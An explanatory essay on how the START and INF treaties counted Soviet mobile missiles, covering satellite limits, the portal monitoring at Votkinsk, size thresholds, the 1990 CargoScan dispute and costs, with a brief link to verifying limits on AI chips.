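# How START counted mobile missiles, and whether its methods could track AI chips

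## Why mobile missiles were hard to count

In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It entered into force on 5 December 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and expired on 5 December 2009. It covered heavy bombers, missiles on submarines and in underground silos, and mobile ICBMs, which are intercontinental ballistic missiles that travel on a road vehicle or a train. Mobile ICBMs needed their own checks because they were designed to move and hide.

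People who work on limits for advanced AI have recently taken an interest in nuclear arms control. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that anyone designing such limits should study how the nuclear powers handled verification. In the agreement he uses as a test case, monitors would compare reports of how AI chips are running with inventories of the chips. Like a mobile missile, a chip leaves a factory that everybody can find and may then go somewhere that outsiders cannot find.

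### What satellites could see

Before the late 1980s each superpower checked the other's missile forces almost entirely from outside, using its own satellites, radars and other sensors. Treaties call these "national technical means of verification". By the late 1980s the satellite images were very detailed. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a Soviet general who put their resolution at 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to see every player on a football pitch.

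This was enough for silos, which are large and don't move. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations of the 1970s, led to limits on launchers and left the missiles themselves uncounted. Because each silo holds one missile, counting silos gave each government a reasonable estimate of how many missiles the other had ready to fire, without either having to let in the other's inspectors.

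Mobile missiles are hard to count because a crew can drive the launcher under trees or into a shed before the next satellite passes. Countries buy mobile launchers because they can be hidden this way. An enemy must find a missile to destroy it in a surprise attack, so a hidden missile remains available for retaliation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the mobility that makes a missile harder to hit also makes it easier to conceal from a treaty monitor.

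The United States had a reason to accept that mobile missiles were hard to find. START's stated purposes included a more stable nuclear balance and weaker incentives to strike first. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire them early. Verification that revealed the location of every Soviet mobile launcher would therefore have worked against the treaty's purposes.

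### The SS-25, the SS-24 and the fear of breakout

The problem became practical in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet Union began to deploy two mobile missiles. The SS-25 carried one warhead and moved by road, while the SS-24 carried ten and moved by rail. (These are the American names; the Soviet names were RS-12M and RS-22.) According to an unclassified count cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, 240 of the Soviet Union's 1,373 ICBMs were on mobile launchers at the start of 1990. The United States had none. It considered putting its ten-warhead Peacekeeper missile on mobile launchers and worked on a small single-warhead missile that could have been mobile, but it never deployed a mobile version of either.

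Those 240 were missiles in the deployed force. American analysts did not know how many the Soviet Union had built in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, explains why. The analysts estimated production by watching the factories with satellites, which could not watch all the time. Traffic at the plants was also heavy enough that the analysts had trouble telling which vehicles carried treaty-limited missiles. The Soviet Union might also have had uncounted missiles in storage before any treaty took effect.

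American planners worried about an unknown stockpile partly because it could allow breakout, a rapid rise above a treaty limit using stored or hidden weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought breakout would be fastest with trains, because a crew could add launcher cars to a train that already had its staff and support cars. Planners also worried about reloading during a war. A mobile launcher is still hard to find after it fires, so its crew might collect a second missile and fire again. An enemy could then fire more missiles than it had launchers.

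The Office of Technology Assessment examined the possible Soviet motives for cheating on ICBM limits and found them all weak. A first strike that disarmed American submarines, bombers and land-based missiles together looked infeasible, even with some extra warheads. Hiding missiles to protect them made little sense because mobile missiles were already hard to hit. And a government preparing to break out of the treaty could stockpile legally produced missiles more cheaply than secret ones.

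The agency still wanted the checks, because people disagreed about how many hidden missiles would matter and it thought cheating should always involve some difficulty or risk. Its best argument was that later treaties might set lower limits. A hundred hidden warheads are less than 2 percent of the 6,000 START allowed, but 10 percent of a force of 1,000. Monitoring too loose for the smaller force would have been a poor precedent for START to set.

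### Learning the number without learning the place

The United States needed to know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had, but the Soviet Union could not safely reveal where they were. The obvious way to count the scattered missiles was to find all of them, which would also have given the United States a list of targets.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as one case of a general conflict between transparency and security. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power by agreement and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that states hold back because inspectors checking for violations would also see things that would help an enemy in a war. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its good conduct by letting inspectors look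 wherever they like.

Their model has one state that may arm and another that may watch it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. With the notation slightly shortened, the first state will not cheat in secret as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than under punishment, and *δ* discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheating state expects to lose, either because the weapons succeed and become known or because the watcher catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so no deal holds if *τ* is below a minimum value. Coe and Vaynman call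 reaching that minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a state can safely allow. The more it opens itself to monitoring, the better its rival would do in a conflict, and past some point the rival gains more by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that monitoring stay below that point. If satellites and spies cannot provide the minimum monitoring on their own, a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

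For silos, satellites alone could meet the transparency requirement. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the first SALT negotiations, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Their example with mobile launchers is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of shorter-range land-based missiles. Crews could move those missiles at night, out of sight of satellites, so the treaty needed inspections. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, but they dropped the idea when their own government concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for a narrower system.

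START was harder to verify than a complete ban because it allowed each side some mobile missiles. Under a ban, one confirmed sighting of a forbidden missile proves a violation. Under START, a sighting proved a violation only if the observer knew that the missile was not one of those permitted. The permitted missiles were also supposed to remain hard to find, and their bases, crews and repair shops could have served illegal missiles of the same type. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, purely for monitoring, banning road-mobile or rail-mobile missiles outright would be better than limiting their number.

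Cost may have been a bigger obstacle to monitoring than Coe and Vaynman's theory assumes. They treat the running cost of monitoring as small compared with the cost of arming, and suspect that money rarely prevents a deal. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that preparing many hundreds of American sites for possible Soviet inspection could have cost tens of billions of dollars, compared with perhaps a few hundred million for some tens of sites. It also raised concerns about industrial secrets and the constitutional rights of private companies. So even a negotiator with no worries about targeting would have wanted to limit inspections to a few well-chosen places.

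Counting missiles at a few well-chosen places also solves most of the targeting problem. A missile still exists after its launcher drives off, but its old position is no longer useful to an attacker. Monitors who count at a factory, whose address is no secret, learn about the size of the force but almost nothing about where it will be next week. Article IX of the US Department of State's *START Treaty* reflects the same compromise. It forbids each side to hide its weapons in ways that impede the other's national technical means, but exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", so each side could still hide its launchers where concealment protected them from attack.

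### The limits, and what counted as a missile

START limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Mobile ICBMs had additional limits. A missile was deployed if the rules counted it with a launcher in service, and non-deployed if it was in storage, repair, transit or a similar declared status.

| Item | Ceiling for each side | Ceiling for rail-mobile types within it |
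|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | none |
| Non-deployed ICBMs for mobile launchers | 250 | 125 |
| Non-deployed mobile launchers | 110 | 18 |

The two governments had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet the limit of 1,100 warheads. The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so they could calculate the total without looking inside any nose cones. For example, 300 SS-25s, at one warhead each, and 80 SS-24s, at ten each, would count as 1,100 warheads, exactly the limit. Miscounting by one missile would therefore change the total by one warhead or ten, depending on the type.

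START limited breakout by capping non-deployed missiles and launchers. A full reserve of 125 SS-24s and 125 SS-25s would carry 1,375 warheads, more than the whole deployed mobile force could carry. But the spare launchers could carry only 272 of those warheads at once, assuming the full allowance of 18 rail launchers and the remaining 92 for road missiles. The other missiles would have had to wait for a launcher to come back empty. START also banned rapid reloading and the equipment for it, though such a ban would do little once a war had begun. According to the Congressional Research Service, the caps limited the size of a breakout but did not remove the risk.

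Mobile missiles also made counting launchers inadequate. Under SALT, a missile without a silo was not much of a threat. An SS-25, however, came in a launch canister, a sealed tube for storing, moving and firing it. The canister replaced much of a silo's fixed equipment, so a missile in a warehouse needed little more than a vehicle to become a usable weapon. START therefore applied its limits to an ICBM as soon as it first left the production plant, whether or not it had a launcher. The limits applied separately to mobile launchers once they left their own plants, and the rules presumed that every deployed launcher held one missile.

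Canisters added another difficulty, because neither a satellite nor a visitor standing next to one could tell whether it was full. The negotiators settled this with a definition. Under Article III of the US Department of State text, a canister counted as containing a missile from the time it first left the place where workers installed the missile until somebody launched the missile or took it out for elimination. Canisters holding training dummies and museum pieces were exceptions, and canisters for different types of missile had to look different. Even the empty canister left by a test launch had to go through a destruction procedure. The rule could overstate the size of a force that had empty canisters, but it denied a cheating country the easiest excuse for an extra canister, which was that it was empty.

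The checks followed what *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the lifecycle principle, under which the parties track each item from its entry into the accounts until its removal. For an SS-25, tracking began at the plant exit, where resident American monitors counted the missile and noted its unique identifier, a production number. Notifications covered its transfer to a base. There, inspectors could compare its number with the declared list, and the American side could ask for launchers to be displayed in the open so that its satellites could count them. If launchers dispersed for an exercise, the treaty required notice and allowed an inspection after they returned. At the end of its service, the missile went to an elimination site, where inspectors confirmed its destruction.

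## The first American monitors at Votkinsk, 1988 to 1994

American monitors had already spent more than six years outside the SS-25 plant when START entered into force. They were there under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The plant was in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. It had assembled the SS-20, a mobile missile that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, whose longer range put it outside the treaty.

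The treaty allowed each side to keep a permanent team of monitors at one of the other's plants. According to National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the American negotiators were especially insistent on this because the permitted missile looked very much like the banned one.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), an official history completed in 1993, explains why the SS-20 and SS-25 were hard to tell apart. The two missiles had similar first stages, their canisters were similar in size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but nobody could see that from outside. The most useful measurement was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American officials feared that the Soviet Union might ship an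 SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, so the monitors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference while the missile was in a sealed canister in a railcar.

### The check at the gate

Up to 30 monitors could live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night, but they could not go inside. The plant had one road exit and one rail exit, side by side. The monitors also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, and the treaty forbade aircraft to land inside it except in an emergency. The monitoring rights could last 13 years, but would end sooner if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one.

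The procedure for each vehicle comes from the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published:

1. Before a shipment reached the gate, the plant had to declare whether it was large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or that missile's longest stage. It also had to say whether the shipment did contain a missile or stage of at least that size and weight.
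2. The monitors could weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it was too small or too light, they let it go.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant had declared no missile, the monitors could look inside. If they found a container that could hide one, the Soviet side had to show that it did not.
4. If the plant had declared a missile, the monitors could measure the canister from outside and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also look inside an opened canister and measure the missile's stages where it lay.

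The two governments later simplified the second step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* gives the working rules the governments signed on 21 December 1989. The monitors gave up weighing vehicles at Votkinsk, and in return the plant opened every railcar at least 14 metres long so the monitors could look inside. Infrared sensors measured passing vehicles, and cameras recorded them.

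Eight openings a year would have been a weak check on their own. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and the monitors picked eight at random. They would have had a 10 percent chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, and about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of five. The monitors also had a reason to save an opening for late in the year, because once they had used all eight, the plant's managers would know that no more canisters could be opened until the next year.

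An X-ray machine could check every missile. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed imaging devices during the treaty talks in Geneva. In the American system, which had the commercial name CargoScan, a cable pulled the railcar past a narrow, fixed X-ray beam at 15 to 18 centimetres a second, and detectors recorded the X-rays that passed through. Each point in the image covered 7.2 millimetres of the railcar's length, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages would have spanned about 28 points, leaving plenty of room for measurement error.

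American inspectors who visited missile bases could also hold a neutron detector at up to 14 points around a canister and compare the readings with a reference set from a known SS-25. If any reading differed by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. It also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice at each inspection, whatever the readings. This method was no use at the factory gate, because the neutrons came from the warheads and new missiles left the factory without them.

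### Soviet monitors in Utah

The United States made nothing that resembled its own banned missiles, so it had no obvious equivalent of Votkinsk. The treaty instead gave the Soviet Union the right to monitor an agreed former production plant, Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile from 1982 to 1987. The first Soviet team, of 22 people, arrived on 2 July 1988, the same day the Americans reached Votkinsk. The Soviet team put off starting work until after the Fourth of July holiday.

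The Soviet monitors at Magna had simpler work but more traffic to check. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out of the 185-acre site each week. Any cargo as large as the Pershing II's first stage had to pass the Soviet checkpoint, where the monitors measured it with a tape and a fixed rod. They also had a right to imaging equipment but chose not to install any. The 1989 memorandum let them look directly at every missile or stage at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across, and the two sides agreed to keep imaging equipment out of the site while that arrangement lasted.

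Because the treaty's rights were reciprocal, what happened at one site affected the other. Harahan writes that Soviet officials at Votkinsk repeatedly raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah. The American commanders often flew to Magna on their trips home to see the conditions there.

### Staff and costs

The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to run all the INF inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. Early estimates for the whole operation were up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency had 241 staff in 1990 and 517 in 1991, by which time it was also preparing for START and other treaties.

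Contractors did most of the work at Votkinsk. The Hughes Technical Services Company won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 and supplied up to 23 of the 30 people on site, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. The rest were military officers and civilian officials from the agency, who dealt with the Soviet side. Soviet builders built three dormitories and an office block for the Americans. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of cargo at -38°F.

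Each government had to pay for its own monitors' housing, although the host country built it. The Soviet team's apartments near Magna cost $1.6 million and came with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, wrote that the monitors had to request any trip off the site a full day ahead and were often refused. Like everyone else there, she worked 12-hour shifts watching the gate.

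### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was very late. The treaty required each host to enable the other side to set up a permanent monitoring system within six months, by December 1988. In June 1989 the CargoScan building was still unfinished, and Soviet officials had not yet approved the technical documents. The US government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without CargoScan. For the first 20 months, the monitors relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year.

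American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and their experts declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected. Harahan lists their concerns as storing data on magnetic tape, the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and X-ray safety. In *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a memoir of his time as an inspector at the site, Lifflander (2015) attributes these concerns to Soviet worries about how a powerful X-ray would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details it might reveal. The worry about design details probably explains the concern about tape, since American weapons analysts could study a stored image at leisure.

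Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, replied that the treaty and the December memorandum already authorised the machine and its procedures, but the Soviet officials disagreed. On 1 March the plant declared a railcar with a missile in it. The monitors measured it and asked for a scan, but the Soviet side would not move it into the scanner. The two sides agreed to park it in an inspection building in the American compound and watch it together while their governments talked.

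It stayed there for eight days. A column in *The Washington Post* claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the American technicians. Lifflander denies this. He recalls that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and once put them on the floor while the group threw a foam football around.

Both sides were under pressure from home. The Soviet Defence Ministry charged the plant for late deliveries, and Soviet officials told the Americans that the charges had reached $27,000. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify compliance.

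On 9 March the plant's officials announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he asked for the canister to be opened. Soviet workers took off the lid, and the monitors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The missile then left without being scanned. Two more left unscanned the same day, after the monitors inspected the railcars by hand. Harahan mentions an opened canister only for the first missile. If the other two canisters stayed shut, the monitors had no direct evidence that those missiles were SS-25s.

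Secretary of State James Baker protested formally to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, but according to Lifflander the Americans classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation. Officials from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed to change how the equipment operated in ways that met the Soviet concerns. Harahan writes that CargoScan could still do everything the memorandum allowed. His chronology has it operating from 21 March, nearly 22 months after the treaty entered into force.

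The Soviet objections may have been convenient, but they had some basis, and it is hard to say which side had the better legal case. The memorandum required the Americans to hand over their operating manuals and discuss them before using the equipment, but it did not require the Soviet side to approve them. It also barred any equipment that could perform functions unconnected with the treaty's inspection requirements, which might have covered a machine that revealed secret design features. Harahan's list of the steps remaining in June 1989 ends with Soviet approval of the equipment and its operating procedures.

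The delay came partly from the order in which the governments settled things. In 1987 they agreed on a right to image missiles. They specified the machine two years later, and were still arguing about how to run it when the first missile arrived for scanning. By then the treaty was in force and the plant was shipping missiles, so each month without a working scanner weakened the American check. The Soviet side controlled the building work and the approvals, and had little reason to hurry until the March standoff held up a delivery. Negotiators could have reduced this problem by testing the equipment and agreeing on its procedures before the treaty took effect, or by making shipments conditional on a working scanner.

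The right to open canisters kept the dispute over X-rays from getting worse. The monitors could identify the first missile by looking inside its canister, without either government conceding the argument. The Soviet monitors at Magna, who had direct access to the missile stages and no imaging machine to install, had no comparable crisis.

### What the monitors learned about the SS-25

The monitors' job was to confirm that no banned missiles left Votkinsk, and in doing so they also counted permitted ones. The inspection protocol required the team leader to report in writing each month how many vehicles had left with a declared missile or large stage. From July 1988, the United States therefore had a count of these loads from the factory gate and no longer had to rely on satellites alone.

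This record gave only a partial count of the Soviet mobile force. It began in 1988, so it did not show how many SS-25s the plant had already made. It also left out the rail-mobile SS-24, which came from another plant, at Pavlograd in Ukraine. START, still under negotiation, would also have to limit the number of permitted missiles. The agency's director, Roland Lajoie, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that some people thought INF verification "a picnic compared to the demands of START".

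The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 declared SS-20s in May 1991. The monitors stayed because the plant was still assembling SS-25s, and the INF Treaty banned new SS-20s as well as existing ones. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitoring under START began at Votkinsk in January 1995. The monitors also kept their INF rights until 31 May 2001, but START itself did not allow them to X-ray missiles.

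## How START monitored the factory exits

Under the INF Treaty, the Americans at Votkinsk had needed to know which kind of missile was in each canister. START permitted the SS-25 but limited the number of mobile missiles, so when START monitoring began in January 1995, they needed to count them. At a Pentagon briefing, a reporter asked how anyone could keep track of missiles moving around so much territory. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency replied that the limit on total numbers was the reason for monitoring the factories.

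Anything large enough to be a mobile missile, or to hold one, had to leave the plant through one gate, where monitors could check it. Most of the treaty's detail concerns what counted as large enough and how to stop anything that size from leaving by another route.

### The fence and the exits

The host, the country that owned the plant, chose the perimeter and built a fence along it. The monitors could install their equipment on a strip of land around the outside. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the two governments had to agree on the strip's boundaries. The host could move the fence, but only after giving notice and agreeing on new boundaries. It also had to pay for moving the equipment, and the monitoring had to continue during the work.

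At most one railway line could run through the main gate, called the portal. The plant could have up to two other road exits, but no other rail exit. Workers could use up to four more exits, each no wider than one metre. The first stage of an SS-25 was 1.8 metres across, so it could not fit through them.

Other rules dealt with ways around the gates. The protocol banned open tunnels under the strip and canals, waterways and open culverts across it. If the host had blocked a tunnel or culvert, the monitors could examine the blockage. The host had to warn them before putting up a crane within 20 metres of the strip, presumably because a crane could lift a load over the fence. Aircraft could land inside the plant if the host told the monitors in advance or, in an emergency, immediately afterwards. This was looser than the INF rule, which allowed only emergency landings.

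The monitors could enter the strip at any time, as long as they told the host's escort. The host had to keep an escort on duty day and night and provide a vehicle promptly, so the monitors could travel around the whole plant.

### Cameras, sensors and seals

The START negotiators settled more technical details in advance than the INF negotiators had before the CargoScan dispute. Annex 9 to the protocol, the US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, specifies what equipment each side could install and how its monitors could use it. Much of the American list matched equipment already in use at Votkinsk. The governments still had to agree on technical specifications before the first delivery. The host could impound any item that could do something unrelated to monitoring, and the two sides could take the dispute to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission,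 the treaty's standing committee.

In the American system, sensors in or beside the road detected an approaching vehicle. Traffic lights and a barrier controlled its passage. Infrared beams and cameras measured its length, with a fixed measuring rod in the picture for scale. Along the fence, the Americans could mount cameras 50 metres apart or closer, with lights and motion detectors. At 50-metre spacing, Votkinsk's 4.7-kilometre perimeter would have required 94 cameras. The Soviet design for the American plant instead used a sensor cable attached to the fence, in lengths of up to 500 metres, which would signal where somebody had broken through.

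The Americans could also seal the gate of a road exit that was not in use. They had to check the seal before the host opened the gate, but nobody had to watch the gate until then.

A camera pointed at the gate might also film the plant, so the governments had to agree on a fixed field of view for each one. The Americans had to be sure that the picture on their screen came from the camera, so the annex allowed them devices to authenticate the signal. Monitors had to send their data home unencrypted, by satellite or over two dedicated telephone lines to their embassy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which has published the US government's commentary on the annexes, Soviet negotiators asked for a ban on sending the data over the ordinary telephone line because they did not want commercial operators to have access to it.

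### How large was large enough

The size threshold had to be low enough to catch every missile but high enough to let ordinary factory traffic through. The negotiators based it on an imaginary cylinder. For a missile that left the plant complete in a launch canister, the cylinder was 90 percent as long and as wide as the canister in its shortest shipping form.

START set the threshold at 90 percent of the canister's size because a missile is smaller than its canister. If the threshold had been the canister's full size, a plant could have moved the missile to a slightly smaller box and sent it through a side gate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, another part of the government commentary, gives this reason for the reduction.

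The Peacekeeper, the American missile covered by these rules, left its plant in separate stages. START counted its first stage as the missile, so the cylinder had the full dimensions of that stage. The US State Department's *Size Criteria to Be Used During Inspections and Continuous Monitoring* gives the following figures, as later amended:

| What the monitors were looking for | Missile used for the measurement | Length | Diameter |
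|---|---|---|---|
| Complete missile leaving a Soviet or Russian plant | RS-12M Variant 2 | 17.46 m | 1.76 m |
| First stage leaving the American plant | Peacekeeper | 8.4 m | 2.3 m |
| Unfinished first stage, Soviet side | SS-24 | 8.2 m | 2.3 m |
| Unfinished first stage, American side | Peacekeeper | 8.2 m | 2.2 m |

The RS-12M Variant 2, which the Americans called the SS-27, is a successor to the SS-25. When START was signed in 1991, the Soviet threshold was based on the SS-25's canister. The same threshold applied at Pavlograd, even though the SS-24 made there had a shorter reference cylinder. This was because the American analysts thought the 90 percent rule would catch any container that could hold either missile.

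The protocol also allowed for small differences in measurement, so a vehicle or box counted as large enough if every dimension was at least 97 percent of the listed figure. For the first row of the table, the threshold was about 16.9 metres by 1.71 metres. A 20-metre pipe one metre across could leave by a side road because it was too narrow.

### From the factory to the open road

A lorry leaving by a side road first passed the sensors. If it was too small to hold a missile, it drove on. If it was large enough, the monitors told the escort, and the host had to send it to the portal. The measuring had to cause as little delay as possible.

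Annex 5, the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, describes the procedure at the portal. At least 30 minutes before any load above the threshold arrived, the escort had to say whether it was a missile or contained one. If so, the escort also gave the number and type in writing. One vehicle could carry several missiles, but each canister could hold only one.

When a vehicle carried a declared missile in a canister, the monitors looked inside the vehicle, measured the canister at points the escort chose, and could read its unique identifier. They accepted measurements within 3 percent of the declared figures. They had no right to open the canister, which could leave once they had finished measuring. At the American plant, Soviet monitors could have looked at and measured the Peacekeeper stage itself, after American workers removed any cover or opened its container.

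A large vehicle that supposedly carried no missile could take longer to clear. The host had to satisfy the monitors that it carried none, but the escort chose how. The monitors might measure the cargo space or its doors, weigh the vehicle, or look inside from a place where they could see the whole interior. A low weight was enough to clear the vehicle, but a high weight could come from a missile or from some other heavy load, so the monitors then had the right to look inside.

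If they saw a closed container, a canister or something under a cover, they could go on to check that object:

- The escort could have a container measured, opened or unloaded.
- For a canister declared empty, workers could take off at least one end cap so that the monitors could see inside, or remove whatever it contained.
- For a covered object above the threshold, workers had to remove part of the cover, or all of it if necessary.

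The monitors also had to keep their own equipment working. If the escort chose a check that needed a device the monitors had not brought, or one that had broken through no fault of the host, the host did not have to offer another check. A missing or broken device could therefore have left a question about a load unanswered.

The commission later added a rule for railcars that had to go out through the portal to change direction and come straight back. The monitors did not have to inspect a railcar on this trip. Instead, the host gave 30 minutes' notice, two monitors stayed with the railcar, and nobody could unload it before it returned.

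### Why the monitors did not need an X-ray

Under START, American monitors could not enter the plant or demand an X-ray. Annex 5 was slightly less strict than the complete ban on imaging described in the DTRA fact sheet. It let the host choose imaging for a container or canister that it had declared free of missiles, perhaps to avoid opening it. If no machine was in place, the host had to give six months' notice. The annex did not provide for imaging a canister declared to hold a missile.

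This was a reasonable concession because START was counting missiles. Suppose a plant manager wanted to get one extra missile out. If he declared it, the monitors would add it to the count. If he put it in a large vehicle without declaring it, he would have to show them what was inside. A vehicle below the threshold would be too small to hold the missile.

An X-ray of declared missiles would mostly have shown whether any canisters were empty. An empty canister did not help the host cheat, because START counted it as full. Inspectors also had less need to look inside to identify the missile type than under the INF Treaty, because START required canisters for different types to look different.

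The size test was weaker against a missile shipped in pieces. The SS-25's first-stage motor was about 7.4 metres long, less than half the length at which a load had to go through the portal. A plant could therefore have sent the motor out by a side road without an inspection, and workers could have assembled the missile elsewhere. The Soviet Union said its mobile missiles left the factory only as complete units in canisters, and the threshold depended on that being true.

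The negotiators partly closed this gap with an extra check at plants making mobile missiles with several warheads. Up to five times a year, each side could inspect smaller vehicles or containers for a first-stage motor with its nozzle attached, using the last two rows of the table. On the Soviet side, this check covered the SS-24 plant at Pavlograd but not the single-warhead SS-25 plant at Votkinsk.

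The SS-25 had a different safeguard. If anyone found one of its stages outside the permitted locations, the treaty would treat the SS-25 as a missile shipped in stages, and the threshold would fall to match. That would have made later cheating harder, but only after someone had discovered the first such stage away from the factory gate.

### Living beside the plant

As under the INF Treaty, each team could have up to 30 members, plus a limited number of extra people for construction, maintenance and shift changes. By 2007 the American members usually spent 3, 6 or 18 weeks at Votkinsk before going home.

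The monitors had much the same legal protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest or prosecute them, search their living quarters or read their papers. They paid no local taxes, and no customs duties on personal belongings. However, the host's officials had the right to enter the monitors' operations centre with an escort from the monitoring team.

This protection made the host careful about whom it admitted. It could turn down a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed short-term inspector only over a criminal indictment, a conviction or an earlier expulsion. According to the government commentary, the rules differed for counter-intelligence reasons, since monitors stayed longer and could move around more freely.

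The host country still set the area in which the monitors could travel, and it could require permission and an escort. They could speak to the host's staff only through the escort, and their radios could use only one agreed frequency. If something at the site looked suspicious, they had to ask the escort to photograph it. The escort took two instant photographs so that each government could keep one. Any two team members could travel to their embassy or consulate once a week.

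The team leader wrote a monthly report, as under the INF Treaty, and had to give it to the escort within three days after the end of the month. The report included the number of vehicles that had left with declared missiles or stages, the recorded measurements, and any photographs. Because one vehicle could carry several missiles, the monitors relied on the written declarations made at the gate for the missile count.

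The escort signed the report too, and the host could add comments. The report had to contain only facts. American officials wanted this rule because they thought governments, not teams in the field, should decide whether the other side had broken the treaty.

### Who paid

The country that chose to monitor a plant paid for most of the operation. It paid for its team's housing, as under the INF Treaty, and for the team's meals, electricity, water, heating, building materials, groundwork, lighting and a storage building of up to 500 square metres.

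The host had to build and maintain the fence. It paid for the two dedicated telephone lines to the embassy and for driving the monitors around the local area. It normally paid for the satellite equipment as well, while the monitoring country paid for the calls.

For short inspections, by contrast, the host paid for the visitors' meals, lodging and transport. A government could therefore send a team for a day or two and leave many of the local costs to the other side, but before stationing a permanent team at a factory, it had to decide whether the information was worth the money.

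### Votkinsk, Pavlograd and Promontory

START named three plants for monitoring. The United States could monitor the SS-25 plant at Votkinsk and the SS-24 plant at Pavlograd. The Soviet Union could monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which made the first stage of the Peacekeeper. The Hercules plant at Magna, where Soviet monitors were already working under the INF Treaty, was not on the START list. According to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the monitoring would also extend to future assembly plants.

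Each side could begin monitoring 30 days after the treaty took effect, and the United States started at both of its sites in January 1995. Votkinsk already had a working system, so the two governments agreed that the Americans would not do a new engineering survey there. American negotiators had wanted surveys of the other plants before the treaty took effect. The Soviet side refused but agreed to exchange survey data within 60 days of signing.

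Monitoring at Pavlograd lasted only about five months, ending on 31 May 1995 by agreement between the United States and Ukraine. The protocol had set the same date as the limit for any plant that stopped making mobile missiles before 31 May 1994. In other cases, monitoring had to end within a year of the host's notice that production had stopped. After monitoring ended, Pavlograd was subject only to suspect-site inspections, which checked that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles.

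A new monitoring site could be slow to set up. After a request, the host had up to six months to provide utilities, materials and groundwork, which was longer than START monitoring at Pavlograd lasted.

### Why the Peacekeeper counted as mobile

For the purposes of continuous monitoring, START treated the Peacekeeper as a mobile ICBM, even though the United States kept it in silos and had no mobile ICBMs in service. The United States had to open the Promontory plant to monitoring, put a unique identifier on each missile and count its spare Peacekeepers against the limit on non-deployed mobile missiles.

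The most likely reason is reciprocity. The protocol gave each side the right to monitor plants that made mobile missiles. Without the Peacekeeper, the United States would have had no such plant, and only the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign monitors at a factory. The INF negotiators had solved the same problem by opening the plant at Magna to Soviet monitors.

It also made sense for the Soviet Union to want to count Peacekeepers, because a large uncounted stock would have mattered if the United States had gone ahead with its idea of a mobile version. The declaration therefore gave Soviet negotiators a right of some practical value and placed little burden on American forces.

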